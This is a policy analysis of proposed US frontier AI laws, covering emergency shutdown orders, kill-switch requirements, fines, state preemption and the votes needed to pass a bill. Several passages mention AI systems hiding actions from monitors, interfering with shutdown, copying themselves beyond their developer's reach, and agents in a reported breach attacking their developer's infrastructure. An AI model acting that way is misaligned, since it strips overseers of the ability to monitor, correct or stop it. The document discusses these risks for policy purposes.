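The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security act only after determining that an incident had occurred. Under the House text, incidents include a model hiding its actions from monitors or interfering with a shutdown instruction, even if nobody is hurt. The hidden attack in the power grid example would probably qualify if it took place outside structured testing. A model's ability to help terrorists build a weapon would not qualify if the model had behaved well.

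Under that bill, Oak would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while the department decided. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. Oak could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, apparently without waiting for the department. The bill doesn't set a standard of proof, so the court would have to decide how much evidence was enough. It also doesn't set an expiry date for orders. The FRONTIER Act gives companies more protection from an order that lasts too long, but the Kill Switch Act would let them go to court sooner.

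The American AI Security Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill are less useful in an emergency. Under the first, the NSA might never look again at an unchanged model that turned out to be dangerous after release. The ban in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not apply to a developer that had cooperated with testing.

### Whether Commerce should have the only emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule.

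The abrupt suspension of Anthropic's models in June explains the appeal of a single procedure, under which a company would know which official could stop its model and how to contest the decision. Trahan called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

But the rule might not prevent another standoff like the one in June, because it applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The June standoff involved export controls, and a future administration could use them again on the ground that foreign rivals were gaining access to the model. Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that the government's real reason was catastrophic risk. It would have to do the same if the government imposed a restriction over cyberattacks that threatened $400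 million in damage, which is less than the bill's minimum.

The rule would also clash with the other bills. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, Homeland Security could order a model shut down after it caused ten unintended deaths. But if the department acted because the model was about to kill 1,000 people, Oak could argue that only the commerce secretary had that power. Oak could raise the same objection to the NSA's conditions on releases if the NSA based them on an imminent catastrophe.

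The FRONTIER Act exempts any law that expressly refers to its emergency section, so the sponsors of the other bills could avoid this conflict by each adding a sentence that does so. The problem is more serious if the commerce secretary refuses to act, because no other official could step in on the same ground. The president could dismiss the secretary, but finding a replacement willing to sign the order would take time. Congress could keep the single procedure but let a second official start it if the secretary failed to answer an IVO's referral within, say, 48 hours.

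The president might also claim independent constitutional authority to stop an attack on the country, whatever the statute says. It is uncertain how far Congress could limit that authority, but a court would probably be reluctant to order a dangerous model turned back on while it decided the question.

### What a kill switch can and can't stop

An order is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

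Much of this is routine for a model that customers reach over the internet. Oak can cancel the digital keys that customers' software uses, stop sending requests to the model, and end the programs running it in each data center. A complete shutdown is harder because Oak needs an accurate list of every place the model runs, including at cloud companies that sell access to it. Oak also has to find the model's agents inside customers' computers and cancel any passwords they hold. An agent may have left behind ordinary programs that keep running after the model stops.

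Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Rep. Lieu's office describes this as matching the government's tools to the severity of the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running during a shutdown. If a hospital used Oak's model to schedule surgery, switching it off without warning could hurt patients. The bill would require Oak to notify users only to the extent practicable, so hospitals would still need a backup.

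In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took days to recognize the agents as its own, and a kill switch would not have helped until someone knew which system to switch off. The agents also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, so developers would need to test shutdown controls regularly and keep them on systems their models can't reach.

The bill's deadlines would make such engineering difficult. The compulsory rules would be due 90 days after enactment, while the voluntary technical standards for shutting systems down could come three months later. The enforcement clause is also weak, because a technical defect that leads to a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If Oak's kill switch failed during an emergency and Oak repaired it three weeks later, it could argue that it owed no fine. Congress should exclude failures to obey an emergency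 order from that grace period.

A kill switch at Oak can't stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, whether a thief stole the weights or the model copied itself there. The government would have to find those computers and persuade or force their owners to turn them off, which might be impossible abroad.

The same is true when a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover a company that only published weights. A FRONTIER Act order could bind that company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to get around the order. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was using them independently. A dangerous open model therefore needs to be stopped before its release, which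 is a good argument for requiring pre-deployment review of such models even if Congress rejects it for others.

### Whether the fines would deter anyone

Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure is uncertain but useful for scale. The table shows what each fine would total if a company with that much revenue broke one rule every day for a year.

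| Violation | Daily fine | Over a year | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, operating without registration | $10,000 | $3.65 million | 0.005% |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties on safety frameworks, reports and IVOs | Up to $1 million | $365 million | 0.5% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | $3.65 billion | 5.2% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most duties | Up to $2 million | $730 million | 1.0% |
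| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million | $7.3 billion | 10.4% |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, refusing to take part in testing | At least $1 million | At least $365 million | At least 0.5% |

The ordinary fines are too small to worry the largest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that reported an escaped model a week late would owe up to $7 million, which OpenAI would earn in about an hour at the reported rate. The fines apply to each violation, so several violations would cost more, but a court could impose less than the maximum. LegisLetter describes the Hawley-Blumenthal fine as a minimum, which would at least stop a court from reducing it to a token amount.

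The same fines would hurt smaller companies much more. Maple, the invented developer with $300 million in yearly revenue, could owe $365 million for one violation that lasted a year. Europe's AI Act avoids this imbalance by basing the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models partly on worldwide revenue, at 3 percent. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, that would be $2.1 billion. Congress could use a percentage of revenue for the biggest companies and keep a dollar limit for the others.

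Fines for defying an emergency order are higher, but a developer might still be able to afford them. If a suspended model earned $20 billion a year, Oak would lose about $55 million in revenue for each day it obeyed and face a fine of up to $10 million for each day it didn't. Court enforcement and the threat of prison would give Oak stronger reasons to obey. The attorney general could ask the Washington court to enforce the order, and the court would have to do so once it found a violation. Anyone, including an executive, who willfully violated the order or directed someone else to could go to prison for up to ten years.

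These penalties depend on someone being willing to enforce them. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could sue over missing reports or a refusal to give an IVO access. Only the US attorney general could sue to enforce an emergency order, so if the Justice Department were reluctant to act against a favored company, the states could not sue over its most dangerous conduct.

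### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill addresses the possibility that an emergency order would come too late. A system much more capable than people might hide its intentions until it could prevent a shutdown, or copy itself beyond its developer's reach. If so, the safest time to stop it is before anyone builds it. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban with a pause on advanced AI work, backed by prison sentences.

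The definition covers AI that matches human cognitive performance or could dominate humans, and it is difficult to apply. Current models outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do. A prosecutor would need to know which tasks count, and whether to compare the model with an average person, the best expert or humanity as a whole. The part about dominating humans is closer to the real danger, but there is no agreed test for it. A developer might learn that it had broken the law only after training the model.

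Enforcement would be easier during the pause, because the government could look for large training runs instead of judging what a finished model can do. Such runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. But developers keep reducing the computation they need, so a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller projects, and inspections would become more intrusive.

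A US law also wouldn't stop laboratories in China or elsewhere. Opponents can argue that the United States would give up medical and scientific advances and still face a foreign superintelligence. Supporters can answer that the United States could not credibly ask others to stop while its own companies continued, and that a race gives every developer a reason to neglect safety. The strength of that answer depends on reaching an agreement that other countries would keep and inspectors could verify, which a domestic bill can't guarantee.

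The ban would also require Congress to accept that no safeguards could ever be good enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves evaluators and the commerce secretary to judge the safeguards for each model. A temporary pause with conditions for ending it would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, since Congress could extend it if the evidence on controlling such systems remained poor.

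## How a bill could pass: state law, votes and the president

Members of Congress disagree about what should happen to state laws on frontier AI, and this could stop a bill from passing even if they agree on audits, testing and emergency orders. President Trump has also rejected new guardrails, and Democrats won't have enough seats to override a veto without Republican votes.

### The three state laws

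California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which calls the three laws very similar. All three require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish information about new models, and the larger developers must also publish a safety framework.

Illinois also requires outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, starting on January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give state officials a copy if asked, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI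 Systems*.

### Three versions of preemption

The June discussion draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training a model, modifying it, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

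The draft would also have reached well beyond those three laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts would have judged a state law by what it does rather than what it claims to regulate. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about what chatbots may say to children could count as regulating development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

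Section 9 of H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce laws that apply to everyone, and set rules for the AI that their own agencies buy. But the section drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

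The word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but all three will be in force before the next Congress can pass anything. A state could argue that its law isn't new and therefore survives, while a developer would answer that "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors could settle this by naming the three laws in the bill.

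If the developer won, there could be a gap in oversight. ARI, the advocacy group that wants the clause changed, says preemption would start immediately. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could no longer make Oak, the invented very large developer, follow its published safety framework, but the federal duty to have one wouldn't begin until March 1, 2028. Illinois would also lose its audits two months before the federal deadline for hiring an auditor.

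*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points to a more lasting danger: the bill does not tie preemption to the federal duties. NetChoice, a tech trade group, has often persuaded courts to block state internet laws on free-speech grounds. If a court decided that compulsory safety reports violate the First Amendment, the federal requirement would disappear while the ban on state requirements could remain. The commentary says adding one sentence to the bill would prevent this.

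Trahan's revision would turn Section 9 into a federal floor, so only weaker state laws would give way.

| State law | June draft | H.R. 9925 as introduced | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loses force for three years | Sponsors want to displace it permanently | The 15-day incident deadline would give way to a stricter federal one; whistleblower protections would probably survive |
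| New York's RAISE Act | Loses force for three years | Sponsors want to displace it permanently | The 72-hour deadline matches the July bill's, so the text needs to say whether equal rules survive |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Loses force for three years, including the audits | Sponsors want to displace it permanently, including the audits | Audits would probably survive where they go further than federal ones |

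It will be hard to judge whether state or federal rules are "more protective", because each can require audits of companies that the other does not. Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million a year on AI. The July bill would not, because the developer's AI spending over three years is below $1 billion. A company that earns $100 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI would need an audit only under the federal bill.

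The revised text will therefore need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions. If they compared whole laws, a judge could decide that California's is weaker because of its slower deadline and strike down its whistleblower protections too. Comparing provisions would keep the stronger rule on each subject, but developers would have to follow a mix of state and federal rules.

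### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that frontier models are a national matter. A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country. The White House made this argument in the legislative framework it sent Congress on March 20, 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The framework would still let states enforce general child-protection laws.

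Trump had already tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the effort. By June it had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

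Companies also object to the cost of following many sets of rules. Using its own assumptions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption.

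It also concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois impose similar requirements on a few very rich companies. Under the Illinois law, developers can meet many of the disclosure requirements with the system cards they already publish, which describe a model's abilities and test results (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)). The cost of complying with all three laws is therefore a weak reason to displace them.

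Future state laws are a better reason. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, Lau and colleagues report, and many candidates had promised to act on data centers and digital surveillance. If ten states wrote their own audit rules, Oak could need ten audits with slightly different questions.

Bullock also argues for a federal law because of what the federal government can do. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. The Commerce Department has long experience of writing such rules and could set minimum standards for both frameworks and auditors. This is a strong argument for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without stopping states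 from going further.

### The case for state authority

On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock's reading of the draft supports their warning. The later FRONTIER Act addresses part of their complaint by limiting preemption to three subjects.

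One of the signers, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had already lost a frontier AI bill to White House opposition. His HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee with no votes against it. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary and won the seat in November.

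If Fiefia proposed his rules again in 2027, Section 9 would probably block those on safety plans and incidents but not those on child-protection plans for chatbots. Trahan's proposal would set a federal minimum, so Utah could keep any stricter rule.

Safety groups argue that states are regulating AI while Congress waits. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed preempting state rules on the development or use of AI (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Bullock considers the laws that states would have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029 more important than the ones they already have. A weak federal law could stay in place for years after the technology had outgrown it, because passing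 an update is much harder for Congress than for the states.

Ted Lieu takes a position between the two camps. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". In November 2026 he said he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond the federal standard. He is now drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that sets minimum requirements, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so his opposition could keep a bill that bars stricter state rules from reaching a House vote.

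Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that state laws have put pressure on Congress to act. These laws also give companies a reason to bargain, since a developer facing several state audit laws might accept a demanding federal law that replaced them. A federal law that set minimum standards and let states go further would give companies much less relief from state rules, so the bill may lose some Republican support.

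As a compromise, Congress could preempt state rules only on subjects where a federal duty has already taken effect, and end the preemption if a court strikes down that duty. Bullock calls this kind of one-for-one exchange "a very reasonable compromise" and thinks most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral. Lieu would probably object unless the federal standard were strict, because states would still lose the power to go further on those subjects.

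### Counting the votes

The table applies the November results to each vote a bill would face. It counts independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats, and assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill. The Democratic total in the House could still rise, because the reported results leave out three seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
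|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill would still pass the House if 41 Democrats voted against it. The Senate is harder, but four Republican votes look attainable. Josh Hawley has his own testing bill, and John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked on a bill with Amy Klobuchar. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit worried about AI risk, also counts John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans who have pushed for action. But these four have not backed the same bill, and a bill that Hawley liked could lose Cruz's vote.

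Six House Republicans have sponsored the main bills or outlines on frontier AI: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Celeste Maloy, Nathaniel Moran and Mike Lawler. Even if all six are in the new House and vote to override a veto, Democrats could need 25 more Republicans. Those members would have to defy a president of their own party, which is harder than voting for a bill he hasn't rejected. Wiblin, who wants strict regulation, expects that a bill that could win that many votes today might be too weak to be very useful.

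A bill can become law even if Trump dislikes it. If he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law without his signature, as long as Congress is still in session. He could also decide that a veto would be unpopular, especially if the bill passed by a wide margin.

Preemption may affect that choice more than any other provision. In his framework, Trump asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a bill that displaced state laws would give him part of what he wants. Trahan's floor would not, because states could add burdens above the federal minimum. Democrats may therefore have to choose between the floor their own members prefer and a ceiling that would make Trump more likely to sign.

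Not all Republicans want broad preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. The moratorium came without federal safety rules, so the vote doesn't show how senators would treat the narrower clause in H.R. 9925.

### Where the main actors stand in public

Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His March request for a national standard suggests that he objects more to restrictions than to legislation itself. He has also backed a voluntary accord with the companies.

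Thune called the duty-of-care bill he is writing with Klobuchar the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would gain support. Cruz said in September that his committee was working on a possible AI markup and that the question was whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's likely next chair, was not part of the talks. She opposes preempting state law if the federal standard is too weak, so a deal between Klobuchar and the two Republicans might need changes to pass the committee.

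Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have asked for a vote on their testing bill. Hawley says the administration already does some of that testing, and he wants to put "a little more process around it" so that it continues. Presenting the bill as a way to formalize existing government testing might make it easier for other Republicans to support.

Trahan's changes, which Obernolte has not endorsed, would undo much of one of the bill's original selling points. In July, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promoted the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and quoted Trahan praising it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Two other co-sponsors, Houchin and the California Democrat Scott Peters, have also argued against a patchwork, so her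 floor may put their support at risk as well as Obernolte's.

The developers want federal rules but disagree about how strong they should be. Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company had published its own federal proposal in June, eight days before Anthropic published its framework. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not stop a model's release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A company can therefore support national rules and still oppose the strongest parts of a bill.

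Trade groups are warier than the developers. NetChoice supported much of the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets. CCIA wants one national standard, but it wasn't among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

### What the press has reported about private pressure

Less is known about what companies and officials ask for in private. There are reports about Anthropic's private draft and the House chairs' lobbying against an AI committee. Lau and colleagues also write that Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists, though that was before hearings on its chief executive and chip sales to China. The White House letter to Utah is stronger evidence because The Next Web quoted it directly.

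These reports show who is trying to influence Congress but not what they would accept. For instance, they don't show whether OpenAI would support compulsory audits if states could also require their own. Members of Congress could ask the companies at public hearings before a committee votes.

### What the polls show

In the September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". This result is hard to interpret because AP's December article includes neither the full question nor the number of people polled. Wiblin cites a similar figure of 67 percent, with 2 percent saying AI is advancing too slowly.

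Gallup asked a more specific question in a spring 2025 survey of about 3,100 adults. Respondents chose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including large majorities in both parties. The survey came before the Hugging Face breach, so it doesn't show any effect the breach had on opinion. It also combined safety with data security, which people may care about for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

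None of these polls shows support for a particular bill. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want Sanders's ban on superintelligence, a yearly audit, or higher taxes on data centers. The questions also don't cover preemption, licensed evaluators or the power to suspend a model. Pollsters could measure support for preemption by describing two bills that differ only in whether stricter state laws survive, and asking people which they prefer. Many respondents would still be hearing about the issue for the first time, and their answers could change once companies and safety groups started advertising.

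The polls can still influence votes. A Republican from a competitive district may find it easier to defy Trump on AI if most Republican voters there want safety rules. But a member who wants to look responsive could vote for a weak bill, since few voters will know the difference between a registered evaluator and a licensed one.

### Passing a bill before January

Lieu told Bloomberg Government that his kill-switch bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. But Republicans still control both chambers, and Mike Johnson decides what reaches the House floor. In September, Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and warned that emergency legislation would make the US lose the race with China (The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*).

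If Congress sent Trump a bill in its final days and then adjourned, he could also block it by leaving it unsigned. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it.

Democrats have a reason to wait, since they will control the committees and the House floor in January. The drawback is that AI companies will keep training more capable models in the meantime.

### The defense bill and the budget

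Members often attach proposals to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. The best known of these is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. A president who dislikes one AI provision in it has to accept the provision or veto the whole bill.

Congress was still negotiating the 2027 defense bill on December 1. The AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe concern chip exports to China and include a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips there. Both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries support adding chip restrictions. These could slow Chinese developers but would not require American companies to submit models for evaluation.

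Adding a measure to the defense bill does not guarantee success either. Opponents of state AI laws tried to attach preemption to the 2026 version and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Supporters of evaluation could try a narrower measure in a later bill, such as requiring an independent safety test of every frontier model the Pentagon buys. Such a rule would avoid the fight over state law, but it would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

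Appropriations bills could give the Commerce Department's AI testing office the money it lacks. Wiblin considers this the most obvious thing to seek in a negotiated budget deal, because a veto could shut down part of the government. But money alone would not make developers cooperate with the office, and the administration could spend the funds slowly or ignore the test results.

Democrats could also use reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue, so Democrats might be able to use it to fund the testing office but probably not to make audits compulsory. Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too.

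Congress could use any of these routes to pass several smaller measures instead of one large law. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections, incident reporting and kill switches might each win large majorities in both parties. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House framework, which also covers child safety and electricity costs. Adding popular provisions could win Republican votes, but each new subject could also involve another committee, as the June draft showed.

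### Hearings and confirmations

Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to call AI executives to testify under oath and, in most committees, subpoena documents. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are training now, how much computing power they use, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. The answers could help Congress better define terms such as "loss of control".

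Hearings can't force a company to change its plans, though executives may correct a problem before they have to explain it in public. Companies may refuse to answer in open session, citing trade secrets or security. Closed hearings would avoid some of those objections but leave the public with less information.

Senators can also question the president's nominees on AI. Confirmation takes a simple majority, so 56 Democrats could reject a nominee for commerce secretary who refused to take model testing seriously. They could not reject the under secretary for AI security, who would run most of the FRONTIER Act's system, because the bill as introduced lets the commerce secretary fill that post without a Senate vote. Requiring confirmation would give senators a say in who licenses the evaluators, but the post could stay empty if they and Trump couldn't agree on a candidate.
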